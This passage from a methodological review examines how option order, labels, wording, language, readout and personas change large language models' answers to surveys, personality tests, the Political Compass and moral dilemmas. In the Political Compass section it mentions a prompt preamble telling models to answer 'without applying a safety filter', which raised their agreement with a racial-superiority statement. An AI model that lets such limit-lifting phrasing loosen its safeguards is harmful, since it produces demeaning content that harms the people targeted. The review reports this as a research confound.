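At about the same time, Tjuatja and colleagues compared changes in models' answers with the response biases known from human surveys. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues note that the models' biases were generally not human-like.

Instruction tuning seems to make models' answers more consistent. In *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of eight open-weight models on 1,235 opinion questions, using five rewordings of each answer scale, six option orders and four label formats. The base models favoured early options and sometimes reversed their position on the same question. Instruction tuning cut the variance of the answers by about half. With randomly ordered options, the tuned models were more consistent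 when the options had no labels. Kandlinger and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of binding a symbol to an option's meaning.

The favoured option differs between these studies. Rupprecht and colleagues found a bias toward the last option, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found one toward the option labelled "A", and the base models in the 2026 comparison were biased toward an early option. A researcher therefore cannot take a correction for order from the literature and has to counterbalance the options for each model and format.

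### The number of options

Adding an option, unlike reordering a list, changes what the model can answer. A respondent with no opinion has to lean one way on a four-point scale but can choose the middle of a five-point scale. When Rupprecht and colleagues added a middle option, the average answers of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral 7B moved closer to the centre on every type of scale, which may partly be because the new option let the models answer more accurately.

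This defense is harder to apply to the results on long scales. With 11 options, every model except the smallest chose the midpoint significantly more often than any other option, across questions on very different subjects. Most models were also less likely to reproduce their original answers on ten-point scales than on four-point ones, although an exact match is less likely by chance when there are more options.

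Removing the "Don't know" option had little effect on the largest models, but Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B drifted weakly towards the centre. These two had often given "Don't know" or invalid replies in more than 30% of interviews. On questions about elections, Qwen gave such replies 91.3% of the time even with the original wording, so an average of its remaining answers would cover fewer than one interview in ten.

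### Paraphrases and yes/no questions

Rupprecht and colleagues found that rephrasing a whole question disturbed most models more than replacing five of its words with synonyms, and that random or adjacent-key typing errors were more disruptive than swapping two letters within a word. They used only one paraphrase per question, written by a model and checked by hand, so an unusual effect could come from that particular wording rather than from paraphrasing in general. Tosato and colleagues prepared 100 paraphrases of each item for their personality tests, which makes it easier to distinguish between these two explanations.

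Schelb and colleagues asked models whether they would divert a runaway trolley, then posed an equivalent dilemma about an airplane crash. The share of usable answers in favour of acting fell from 100% to 75% for GPT-4o and from 100% to 46% for Qwen 2.5 72B, but rose from 30% to 100% for Aya-23 35B. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B chose to act every time. The two stories have the same moral structure but describe different events, so these changes are weaker evidence of a prompt artifact than a change caused by swapping in a synonym would be.

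Another kind of rewording turns a choice between two options into a claim to accept or reject. People tend to agree with such claims whatever their content, a habit called acquiescence bias. Tjuatja and colleagues had found no consistent pattern of this kind in models of the Llama 2 and GPT-3 generation. But they had used only 176 questions and had added phrases like "wouldn't you say", which make the meaning of "yes" ambiguous. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test with about 7,600 questions on legal texts in English, German and Polish. Five models received each question in five forms, four of which are:

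- Neutral: "What kind of clause is this?", with the answers "Valid" and "Void".
- Yes/no: "Is this clause valid?"
- Agree: "Do you agree that this clause is valid?"
- Disagree: "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

The fifth form began "Don't you agree". If the models were acquiescent, the second and third forms would produce more answers equivalent to "valid", the first option. In English they produced fewer in every model. These percentages follow from Braun's counts for the 3,394 English questions:

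| Answers equivalent to the first option | Neutral | Yes/no | Agree | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86% | 59% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 80% | 38% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88% | 71% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 37% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 37% | 42% | 43% |

Braun concludes that the models tend to answer "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. The yes/no results fit this conclusion, since "no" was 31% to 203% more common than the equivalent answer to the neutral question. The results for the disagree form do not fit it well. Answering "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, so the natural baseline is how often the model chose "valid" in the neutral form. Braun instead compares these answers with how often the model chose "void".

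Llama 3.1 8B chose the first option 2,915 times in the neutral form, so a consistent model would have answered "no" to 2,915 of the disagree questions. It did so 1,390 times. All five models said "no" to the disagree questions less often than their neutral answers implied. In every reworded form, the models shifted away from the first option, as if they had become more willing to reject the statement that the clause was valid. The neutral form always listed that option first, so a preference for early options could have inflated the first column. Distinguishing a preference for a word from a preference for a meaning or a position requires a design that varies all three.

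The evidence against a general tendency to agree is sound for these English questions. In German and Polish, the phrasing also changed the answers, but in no consistent direction. The questions had correct answers, unlike the items in a personality test or a value survey, where no fact outside the model determines whether "yes" is right.

### Question order and the QQ equality

An earlier question can change the answer to a later one. In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked Americans whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. It asked half the sample about Clinton first and the other half about Gore first.

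| | Clinton | Gore |
|---|---|---|
| Asked first | 50% | 68% |
| Asked second | 57% | 60% |

Each man's rating moved towards the other's. The share of people who gave the two men different answers, however, was almost the same in both orders: 22.1% in one and 22.5% in the other. This regularity is the QQ equality, short for "quantum question", because it follows from a model of judgment that borrows its mathematics from quantum theory. For two yes/no questions A and B, let p_AB be the probabilities of the answers when A comes first and p_BA the probabilities when B comes first. Then

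q = [p_AB(A yes, B no) + p_AB(A no, B yes)] − [p_BA(B yes, A no) + p_BA(B no, A yes)]

and the equality states that q = 0. It held closely across 72 sets of human data, most of them national surveys.

Quantum theory is not needed to explain the equality, since *Auditing Question-Order Effects* proves that ordinary repetition also produces it. Suppose that 40% of respondents repeat their first answer when asked the second question and the rest answer it independently. Gore's rating would then fall from 68% in first position to 60.8% in second, and Clinton's would rise from 50% to 57.2%, both close to what Gallup found. The share of respondents whose two answers differ would be 0.6 × (0.5 × 0.32 + 0.5 × 0.68) = 0.30 in both orders, so q would be exactly zero. The actual share was about 0.22, so this simple account does not fully describe the poll.

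The equality is useful for testing models because it allows order effects but limits their form. In July 2026 the audit applied it to Qwen3-4B, a small instruction-tuned model, using 18 pairs of questions. Ten came from historical surveys, three repeated such pairs with other names, such as Tony Blair and Gordon Brown, and five were new. The procedure for each pair was as follows:

1. Ask the first question and read the probabilities of its two answer labels.
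2. Enter one of the answers into the conversation as the model's own, ask the second question and read the probabilities again.
3. Do the same for the other answer, and weight each branch by the probability of the answer that opened it.
4. Repeat everything with the questions in the opposite order.

The equality counted as satisfied if q was within 0.02 of zero. It failed for 13 pairs and held for five.

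The paper warns against reading much into these verdicts because the answers were saturated, meaning that in 17 of the 18 pairs, most of the readings put more than 99% of the probability on one answer. The model behaved like one respondent with a fixed answer in each context, unlike a human poll, where 50% reflects many people with different views. If an answer flips when the order changes, q can jump from nearly 0 to nearly 1. Telling the model to answer as an average American of the survey year did not help. Seven of eight pairs remained saturated, and q for one pair moved from −0.01 to −1.00, its lowest possible value.

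Swapping the letters "A" and "B" between the options also changed the verdict for four of the 13 pairs that used letters. For Clinton and Gore, q was −0.56 with one assignment and +0.92 with the other, so the average of +0.18 does not describe the model's behaviour under either assignment.

In one of the pairs that satisfied the equality, the order of the questions still affected the answers. In one order, the model answered "no" to both questions with near certainty. In the other, averaged over the two letter assignments, it answered "yes" to both with a probability of 0.39 and "no" to both with a probability of 0.61. The two answers never differed from each other, so q was zero, but the order changed the probability of "yes" by 39 percentage points, which a researcher who reported only that the equality held would have missed.

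The audit recommends checking for saturation before treating next-token probabilities as a distribution of survey responses. It covered a single small model, so it does not establish how common saturation is. Saturation is the reverse of what Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found in base models, whose adjusted answers were spread almost evenly. Neither pattern resembles the varied distributions of a human population.

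### Earlier conversation

*CAPE*, which keeps earlier questions and answers in the prompt, found that some models were more sensitive to question order than others.

Unrelated conversation can also change test scores, even when the scores are stable across fresh runs. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) had models play patients and fill in a standard questionnaire on eating disorders. When each run started a new conversation, the standard deviation averaged 2% to 4% of the mean in five of six models, and 30% of item-condition combinations had the same score in all 50 runs. But over a neutral dialogue of nine exchanges, scores rose in four of the five models tested.

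*Stable Personas* (2026) found much less change. Its simulated people's self-reported scores changed by 0.20 points or less, on average, between the sixth and eighteenth turns of a conversation. For the personas with the most pronounced traits, however, an observer's ratings fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on how the prompt described the persona. A persona can therefore come across differently even when its questionnaire score stays steady. The two experiments used different personas and questionnaires, and either difference could explain why only one found a drift in questionnaire scores.

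### How much of the sensitivity comes from the readout

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) objects that much of the measured sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers read the answers, not from the models. Two findings give this objection some support. Wang and colleagues found a mismatch between first tokens and written replies, and Ahnert and colleagues found better agreement across option formats in generated answers.

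This applies most directly to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who relied on first-token probabilities. Part of the A-bias they measured might disappear in written answers. The QQ audit also used first-token probabilities and checked them against sampled answers, which matched. But the model was instructed to reply with a single label, so the samples came from the same distribution as the probabilities. The match therefore rules out a calculation error but doesn't show what the model would have written in a longer answer.

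The objection does not apply to the other main results. Rupprecht and colleagues had the models generate their answers and extracted the labels with a pattern-matching rule that was correct on every reply in a hand-labelled sample. In Braun's experiment, 99.4% of the replies to yes/no questions were just the word "yes" or "no". Schelb and colleagues let the models generate text and matched it to the options afterwards. In a trial with another questionnaire, their method could not match about 1% of replies in the format they adopted. Reading errors could explain the reversal of the depression inventory only if they were common and favoured opposite ends of the list in the two orders, and nothing in these studies suggests that they did.

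A more serious difficulty is that all three experiments required the model to choose one of the listed options. According to Rupprecht and colleagues, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) found that models often contradict their multiple-choice answers when the same question is open-ended. A model with no settled position still has to choose, and the order of the options may then determine its choice. The order effect would be real, but it would reveal little about what the model writes when it is free to qualify its answer or decline to take a side. Rupprecht and colleagues could not test this, because the models rarely produced a valid label without being forced.

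Free text is not a neutral standard either. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický asked models World Values Survey questions in three languages. The results changed significantly depending on whether the prompt had the model answer directly or reason first. They also changed depending on whether decoding always took the most probable token or sampled from the alternatives. A longer answer avoids the peculiarities of the first token but introduces other methodological choices. The readout is therefore best treated as another factor in the design, with the same questions and the same changes of order and wording tested under each version.

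### What one change at a time leaves open

Changing one feature at a time cannot reveal interactions, so each of these results may hold only for its baseline prompt. Rupprecht and colleagues used a single instruction throughout, and Braun tested one sentence pattern for each form of question.

Rupprecht and colleagues included one combined condition, in which they paraphrased the question and reversed its options. It left the fewest questions with unchanged answers in eight of the nine models. This could occur without an interaction, because each alteration can change an answer on its own. For example, if reversal leaves 50% of answers unchanged and paraphrasing independently leaves 60% unchanged, the two together will leave 30% unchanged. Their data contain all four cells needed to estimate the interaction, but the robustness measure compares each altered version only with the original,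 so the published shares cannot show whether one alteration changes the effect of the other.

A single-feature experiment also does not show how large an effect is relative to the differences the test is meant to detect. Suppose reversing the options lowers a model's extraversion score by 0.3 on a five-point scale. That shift is too small to hide a 2.5-point difference between an introverted and an extraverted persona, but it could change which of two models without personas appears more extraverted if their scores differ by 0.2.

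The depression inventory resembles the second case, because changing the order moved two models across the same severity categories that had separated the models originally. The eating disorder questionnaire compares more favourably, because healthy personas scored near the bottom of the scale, far from the simulated patients, and repeated runs varied by only a few per cent. Without a persona, however, the models' default scores covered nearly the whole scale. To judge the size of a prompt effect relative to the effect of the construct, researchers have to vary the construct in the same experiment.

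## Experiments that cross every feature

Huang and colleagues first posted their crossed experiment in 2023 and extended it to newer models in 2024. They ran the Big Five Inventory on GPT-3.5-Turbo once in each of the 2,500 settings. They set the sampling temperature to zero, so the model always gave its most probable answer. Each run produced five trait scores, each the mean of eight to ten items.

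The estimated main effect of each level is the difference between its mean score and the mean at all other levels of the same factor, for instance between English and the other nine languages. The design has 27 levels and the inventory has five traits, so there are 135 comparisons. Only seven differences exceeded 0.15 points on the five-point scale, and five of these came from the item wording and two from the order of the options.

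Comparing one level with the average of the rest understates how much two versions can differ. One of the five sets of item wordings gave an extraversion score 0.26 above the mean of the other four sets, and another gave a score 0.29 below. The two sets therefore differ by about 0.44. Each set rewords all eight extraversion items, and shifts in opposite directions cancel in the overall score, so scores on single items probably shifted more.

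Huang and colleagues also compared the spread of the scores across settings with the spread among people who had taken the test. The table gives the standard deviations.

| | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.73 |
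| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| People | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

They conclude that GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini all answer consistently. The figures do not support this for GPT-4-Turbo, whose scores on three of the five traits varied more across prompts than human scores vary across people.

A clustering algorithm marked 77 of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 2,500 results as outliers. According to Huang and colleagues, nearly all of them came from settings that combined numeric labels, descending order (in which 1 means strong agreement) and either Arabic or Chinese. This can't be exactly right, because only 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 settings have all three features, so at least 27 of the outliers must have lacked at least one. But if most of the outliers do have all three, an interaction between the features produced them. Numeric labels in English gave ordinary results, and so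 did Arabic with lettered options.

Main effects can easily miss a problem of this kind. If a trait score fell by a full point in all 50 settings, the mean for numeric labels would fall by 0.10 and the mean for descending order by 0.04. Both are below the 0.15 threshold, but a researcher who used one of those settings would get a score a full point too low.

Huang and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo had trouble matching the numbers to their meanings in those two languages. It may have treated 5 as strong agreement, as in most questionnaires. Converting the answers would then reverse the score, turning an openness score of 4.3 into 1.7.

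They did not cross item order with the other factors but tested it separately in 100 of the settings. Extraversion averaged 4.11 with the items in their original order and 3.94 in random orders. They found no significant difference and concluded that item order does not affect the scores, but the gap of 0.17 is larger than the threshold they applied to the other factors.

### Order, labels, framing and explanations

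Nobody knows what GPT-3.5-Turbo's extraversion score ought to be, which makes it hard to prove that a given prompt biases it. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, avoided this difficulty by choosing a task with a known unbiased result. They drew three sets of five items at random from a category such as countries, and asked GPT-4 whether the second or the third set was closer to the first. Since chance alone decides which set is which, an unbiased model should pick each of the two candidates about half the time. They crossed five factors with two levels each:

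- The labels are letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *).
- The first candidate has the label B or the label C (or the equivalent symbols).
- One candidate set comes first or the other does.
- The question is which set is "closer" or which is "farther".
- The prompt requests an explanation or forbids one.

This makes 2⁵ = 32 prompts for each trio of sets, or 5,760 requests for 180 trios. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, at temperature zero, failed to complete the task 313 times. In the remaining cases it chose the first option 63.2% of the time, and with lettered sets it chose B over C 74.3% of the time.

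The crossing also shows how the biases depend on the rest of the prompt.

| Prompts | First option chosen | B chosen over C |
|---|---|---|
| Letters as labels | 53.6% | 74.3% |
| Symbols as labels | 73.4% | n/a |
| Explanation forbidden | 67.9% | 78.8% |
| Explanation requested | 58.3% | 69.5% |
| "Closer" | 70.4% | 79.7% |
| "Farther" | 56.4% | 68.6% |

GPT-4 showed little preference between symbols, choosing % over * only 54.2% of the time, but using symbols as labels increased its preference for the first option by 20 percentage points. Someone who studied labels alone would miss that increase and recommend symbols. Brucks and Toubia suggest that the model relies more on position when the labels are weak cues. The bias was strongest with the prompt that many users would write by default, in which the sets are labeled A, B and C in that order and the question is which one is closer. GPT-4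 chose B 91.7% of the time with that prompt.

The same remedy could have opposite effects in different models. Requesting an explanation weakened the preference for the first option in GPT-4 but strengthened it in GPT-3. Llama 3.1 showed no benefit from symbols. Its most biased prompt was the "closer" question with symbols in their usual order, where it chose the first option 99.4% of the time.

In a second experiment, Brucks and Toubia tested whether a warning would help, using single words in place of sets and 64,800 requests. They told GPT-4 in some prompts that the order and labels were random, and in others that the experimenter had chosen them. The remaining prompts included neither statement. GPT-4 chose the first option between 63.8% and 65.0% of the time in all three conditions. With Llama 3.1, either statement turned the preference for the first option into a stronger preference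 for the second.

Asking each question in all 32 forms and taking the majority answer did work. Over all trios, the arbitrary "Set 2" then won 50.01% of the time with GPT-4 and 50.06% with Llama 3.1. To see why, suppose a model picks Set 2 with a probability of 0.8 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second, for an average of 0.6. Each candidate comes first equally often, so the remaining preference of 0.1 above an even split must come from the content or from something the design did not balance.

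But an even split can also mean that the content had no effect, as with Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' base models. Brucks and Toubia therefore also checked accuracy by running the 32 prompts on single words and comparing the answers with a rough independent measure of similarity, based on how words occur together in text. Aggregated answers agreed with this measure better than individual answers did. This second result is the better argument for aggregation, because it suggests that the majority vote recovered some of the content that the single prompts had obscured.

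The models in these experiments are now old, and newer ones can have much smaller average biases. In the opening questions of *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), listing a verdict first raised its share by only 2.1 percentage points on average. But option order can still interact strongly with question format. In follow-up questions, GPT-5 mini leaned towards the first option by 15.8 points when asked openly to restate its view, and towards the last option by 23.3 points when asked a yes/no question.

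Brucks and Toubia conclude that no prompt is neutral, and that looking for the best one may be futile. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) supports this with simulated survey respondents, whose accuracy can be measured against human data. One configuration of GPT-3.5 Turbo, with full demographic details and a high temperature, ranked at the 27th percentile for reproducing the association between two particular attitudes, but came first in another study for reproducing a whole table of associations.

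### Prompt effects compared with differences between personas

Schwager and colleagues varied the construct itself, which neither of these crossings did. They crossed their four prompt components (persona description, instruction, item wording and option labels) with five distinct personas. They tested 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on the Big Five Inventory and on the Short Dark Triad, a questionnaire about narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy.

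Their readout gives a probability for each of the five options, so they compared distributions using the 1-Wasserstein distance. To turn one distribution into another, probability has to move along the scale, and the distance is the smallest possible total of the probability moved times the number of scale points it moves. For a Likert scale, this equals the sum of the absolute differences between the cumulative probabilities. Here is an invented example for one item with two sets of labels.

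| Option | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability with numbers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability with letters | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Cumulative, numbers | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Cumulative, letters | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Difference | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 |

The distance is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.8 scale points. Here it equals the difference between the means, 3.8 and 3.0, but it can be larger than that difference. For example, a model that always answers 3 has the same mean as a model that answers 1 half the time and 5 the other half, but the distance between their distributions is 2.

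For one persona and one item, the 625 equivalent prompts form 195,000 pairs. Schwager and colleagues averaged the distance over all the pairs, then over the 220 combinations of persona and item. On the Big Five Inventory, this average ranged from 0.50 for Ministral 3 3B to 1.05 for Qwen3 0.6B, so two prompts meant to be equivalent produced distributions that were, on average, half a scale point to a full point apart. The distance shrank with model size in the Llama family, but Gemma's larger model had a greater distance (0.64) than its smaller one (0.54).

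To measure each component's effect, they also changed one component at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeated this for every combination of the others. The instruction had the greatest effect in the Qwen models and the option labels in the Llama models. Llama 3.2 1B hardly responded to some of the components. Schwager and colleagues infer that it failed to process those parts of the prompt, rather than being robust to changes in them, because it hardly responded to the personas either.

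They then calculated how much of the variation each component explains. The total variation for one item is

SS_total = (1/N) × Σ d²

where N is the number of cells, here 3,125, and the sum runs over the squared distances d between all pairs of cells. The variation within component k, SS_within(k), uses only pairs that share a level of k and divides the sum for each level by the number of cells at that level. The component's share of the variation is then

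R²(k) = (SS_total − SS_within(k)) / SS_total

and the artifact share is the sum of the four prompt components' R², divided by that sum plus the R² of the persona. Suppose there are only two personas and two sets of labels, and the model puts all its probability on one option in each cell:

| | Numbers | Letters |
|---|---|---|
| Introvert | 2 | 3 |
| Extravert | 4 | 5 |

The six squared distances between cells add up to 20, so the total variation is 20/4 = 5. The two cells of each persona are 1 apart, so the variation within personas is 1²/2 + 1²/2 = 1, and the persona explains (5 − 1)/5 = 80% of the total. The two cells of each label set are 2 apart, so the variation within label sets is 2²/2 + 2²/2 = 4, and the labels explain (5 − 4)/5 = 20%, which is the artifact share.

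The artifact share exceeded 50% for most Big Five Inventory items in most models. In the smallest models, the personas explained almost nothing. They explained more as models approached 14 billion parameters, but even then the artifact share for some items stayed above 50%. It was higher for the Short Dark Triad, where the median item was between 80% and 100% in most models. Schwager and colleagues conclude that none of the models was robust enough for their tests.

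The artifact share can exceed 50% even when the persona explains more of the variation than any single prompt component. If the persona explains 20% of the variation and each of four prompt components explains 6%, the artifact share is 24/44, or about 55%. Adding a fifth component could only raise it. Because the share adds up the effects of whichever components the experiment varies, it is useful for planning an experiment but difficult to compare with the share from an experiment that varies different ones.

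The measure can also be too low, because it counts only main effects. Suppose that in the example above the model still answers 2 for one persona and 4 for the other when the options are labeled with numbers, but answers 3 for both when they are labeled with letters. The personas then differ only when the labels are numbers. But the average answer is 3 with either set of labels, so the labels explain 0% of the variation and the artifact share is zero. The persona explains 50%, and the interaction between persona and labels, which the formula omits, explains the rest. Schwager and colleagues chose not to estimate interactions because the models' sensitivities were so idiosyncratic, although their design contains every cell needed to do so.

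Schwager and colleagues also cite Qwen3 8B as evidence that the readout does not explain the variation. The model gave only 0.1% of its probability to tokens other than the options, yet its average distance was still 0.63. This rules out poorly formatted answers as the cause in that model, but they leave open whether written answers would vary as much as first-token probabilities. They had no human comparison group and did not test large commercial models. The artifact shares also leave out option order, which they did not vary.

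### A political questionnaire in 14 languages

Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (*Navigating the digital spectrum*, 2026) included option order among the features they varied and used somewhat larger models. They gave the Political Compass Test to eight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The test has 62 propositions, each with four possible answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". It scores the respondent from −10 to +10 on an economic axis (left to right) and a social axis (libertarian to authoritarian). The models answered without a persona, as a centrist, and as a supporter of each of the four corners of the compass.

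Debevc and colleagues tested a sample of the possible prompt combinations. Language, introductory text, instruction, position of the options, type of answer code, order, and the length and wording of the persona make 134,400 combinations. With 62 propositions, testing them all would take 8.3 million evaluations for a single model and persona. The researchers drew 300 combinations by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads a sample evenly over the levels of every factor. Each of the 14 languages appears about 21 times and each instruction about 60 times, which is enough to estimate main effects. Each pairing of a language with an instruction appears only about four times, and the researchers caution that the sample cannot identify every interaction.

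They reverse the order of the answer texts and the order of the answer codes independently, whereas Huang and colleagues' design changes both together. This gives four versions, and they average the results. In the usual order, a model that always picks the first option strongly disagrees with every statement and scores +4.36 on the social axis, a clearly authoritarian position. Averaged over the four versions, the same model scores zero on both axes.

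A score near zero could mean either that a model holds moderate views or that it does not respond to the propositions' content. To tell these apart, Debevc and colleagues measured how often a model's most probable answer pointed in the direction that its persona called for, or in the libertarian-left direction when it had no persona. Random guessing would score 0.50. Gemma 3 1B scored 0.50 under every persona and on both axes, so its politics cannot be inferred from its position at the centre of the compass. Without a persona, Gemma 3 27B scored 0.71 on the economic axis and 0.70 on the social one.

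Language was among the strongest prompt factors, typically shifting a position by 0.5 to 0.8 points. It rarely changed the order of the personas, and shifts were no larger in Slovenian or Persian than in French or German. Nearly all the other factors also had statistically significant effects, but with 5,400 runs per model, even small effects can be significant. Compressing the model's weights to 4 or 8 bits had the smallest effect. Language also affects some larger commercial models. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) put 48 Swiss referendum questions to nine flagship models in four languages, and consistency across the languages ranged from 50% for a Mistral model to 98% for GPT-5.4.

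The persona affected answers far more than the language did, at least in the larger models. Gemma 3 12B scored −7.4 on the economic axis as a Marxist and +6.9 as a supporter of laissez-faire. One persona, the authoritarian leftist, worked partly. With it, the average model above 1 billion parameters gave left-wing answers to 74% of the economic propositions but authoritarian answers to only 48% of the social ones. Refusals were too rare to explain this.

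One of the introductory texts may not belong in the same factor as the others. It tells the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote out their answers before choosing an option, this text raised agreement with a proposition about racial superiority by an average of 1.3 steps on the four-step scale. A human reader would not consider it equivalent to the other introductions, so some of the variation that the analysis attributes to context is a response to different content.

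Debevc and colleagues also calculated the effect of lowering the temperature. The models' answers became less random but more sensitive to the prompt, and the total variation stayed roughly the same. For example, a model might agree with a probability of 0.55 under one instruction and 0.45 under another. The expected answer differs little between the two, but at temperature zero the model always agrees under the first instruction and always disagrees under the second. Brucks and Toubia worked at temperature zero, so some of their most striking percentages could reflect slight preferences that recurred across prompts.

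Changing the readout had a larger effect than changing the language. When the Qwen models reasoned at length and wrote an answer before choosing an option, their positions were 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian than with direct scoring. Only 12 prompts per model matched exactly between the two procedures, so the size of the shift is uncertain. In a larger comparison within the written format, reasoning moved the Qwen models 0.33 points to the left on average. It also roughly halved the spread of results across prompts, but the runs with and without reasoning used different temperatures, which could account for some of this.

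### Why the conclusions differ

Huang and colleagues found satisfactory reliability, while Schwager and colleagues found that artifacts dominate. Both studies used the Big Five Inventory and varied instructions, item wording and labels, but they differ in almost everything else.

| | Quantity compared | Readout | Yardstick | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Mean of 8 to 10 items | Generated answers | Differences between people | Three commercial models and Llama 3.1 8B |
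| Schwager and colleagues | Distribution of answers to one item | Option probabilities | Differences between five everyday personas | 13 open models, up to 14B |
| Debevc and colleagues | Weighted total on each axis | Option probabilities | Differences between political personas | 8 open models, up to 32B |

Averaging over items hides much of the change in individual answers. If a change of prompt shifts eight items independently, with a standard deviation of 0.6, their mean shifts by only about 0.6/√8 = 0.21. A uniform shift can shrink even more when some items are reverse-keyed. If a new instruction raises the answer to every extraversion item by 0.6, and five items are forward-keyed and three reverse-keyed, the score rises by (5 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.6)/8 = 0.15, which is equal to the threshold Huang and colleagues used. Schwager and colleagues would record a distance of 0.6 on all eight items.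 A researcher who needs only the trait score can reasonably use the smaller figure, but anyone who interprets single items, as is common in opinion surveys, has to consider the larger one.

Huang and colleagues offer a similar explanation for why their results differ from those of Gupta and colleagues, who found in 2023 that GPT-3.5-Turbo's personality scores changed between three instructions. They attribute the difference to Gupta's team using the most frequent of several responses, while Huang's team used the average.

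The raw amounts of variation in the two studies are closer than their conclusions suggest. If scores are roughly normally distributed, two random draws differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average. Trait scores from two of Huang and colleagues' settings would then differ by an average of 0.43 to 0.50 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 0.73 to 0.88 for Llama 3.1 8B. Schwager and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B and found an average distance of 0.58 between its answers to one item. On the only model both teams tested, Huang and colleagues, who concluded that scores were reliable, therefore found at least as much variation, perhaps because they also varied the language and the option order. They describe this model as less consistent than the others.

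The yardstick therefore explains much of the disagreement. A spread across prompts that is smaller than the spread among people would be reassuring if the aim were to tell apart models that differ as much as people do. With a standard deviation of 0.8 between respondents and 0.4 between prompts, real differences would make up 0.64/(0.64 + 0.16) = 80% of the variance in scores. But the models in the experiment were more alike, with average extraversion scores of 3.89 for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 3.58 for GPT-4-Turbo. If one setting were chosen at random for each model, and the distributions were again assumed to be normal, GPT-4-Turbo would appear more extraverted in over a third of cases. A fairer human comparison would be the change in one person's score when the form is reworded, which neither study measured.

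The personas that Schwager and colleagues used for comparison have the opposite weakness. They came from a general collection, and one persona's interests, Antonia Crockett's yoga and street photography, reveal little about how talkative she is. The researchers concede that the personas may contain too little information about the traits. Stronger descriptions would have reduced the share of variance due to artifacts. When Huang and colleagues told GPT-3.5-Turbo to be a reserved person, its extraversion averaged 2.19 across prompts, compared with 4.10 when they told it to be full of energy. With equal numbers of runs for each, the two descriptions would account for about 86% of the variance, leaving 14% for everything else. Political personas similarly dominate the variance in the larger models that Debevc and colleagues tested. These descriptions come close to stating the answers, though,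 so a large effect partly reflects the model following an instruction. An artifact share therefore applies only to the combination of model, questionnaire and personas that produced it.

The effect of a single factor, such as language, is more consistent across the studies. Debevc and colleagues found that changing the language shifted scores by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a 20-point range, which is equivalent to 0.10 to 0.16 on a five-point scale. The largest language effect in Huang and colleagues' data was 0.14. Shifts of this size are negligible compared with the difference between a Marxist persona and a free-marketeer persona, but they could change the result of a comparison between two models that answer without a persona.

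Differences in models and readouts probably also contribute, but nobody has isolated their effects. Model and readout are confounded across the two personality studies because the commercial models generated their answers, while the small open models supplied option probabilities. Ahnert and colleagues' comparison of readouts suggests that generated answers would vary less across option formats. Schwager and colleagues' design needs only a distribution over the options, which repeated sampling can supply, so a researcher could run it on a large commercial model without changing the prompts.

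## Separating a yes or no answer from its wording and position

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models' answers to 22 dilemmas with those of a representative sample of 285 Americans. In the moral dilemmas, the models favoured inaction over action more strongly than people did. In a second study with 490 participants, they replicated this and found that every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", which people did not. Rephrasing a question could therefore change a model's decision about the same action. Braun found a similar tendency to answer "no" to questions about legal texts.

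It is hard to tell why a model answers "no". Suppose the prompt is "Do you approve of paying the ransom? Answer only with yes or no." A model that answers "no" rejects a claim, produces a particular word and picks the last option. The usual check is to replace "approve" with "oppose", which should make a consistent model switch its answer. If the model answers "no" both times, its answers conflict, but the check can't show whether it is biased toward rejecting claims, toward the word "no" or toward the last option, because both prompts confound the three.

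In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang (2026; not the Huang who led the Big Five experiments) built a crossed set of questions to separate a yes or no answer from its wording and position. The 20 dilemmas come from the materials of Cheung and colleagues and include cases of assisted suicide and tyrannicide. Each sets an action with better overall consequences against a moral rule. Huang put them to ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations that differ mainly in the amount of reasoning requested. The main data come from 1,353,104 requests, each in a fresh conversation at temperature 1. Some models refused two dilemmas about a vet, so the main results use the other 18.

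### Stance and bias from a pair of questions

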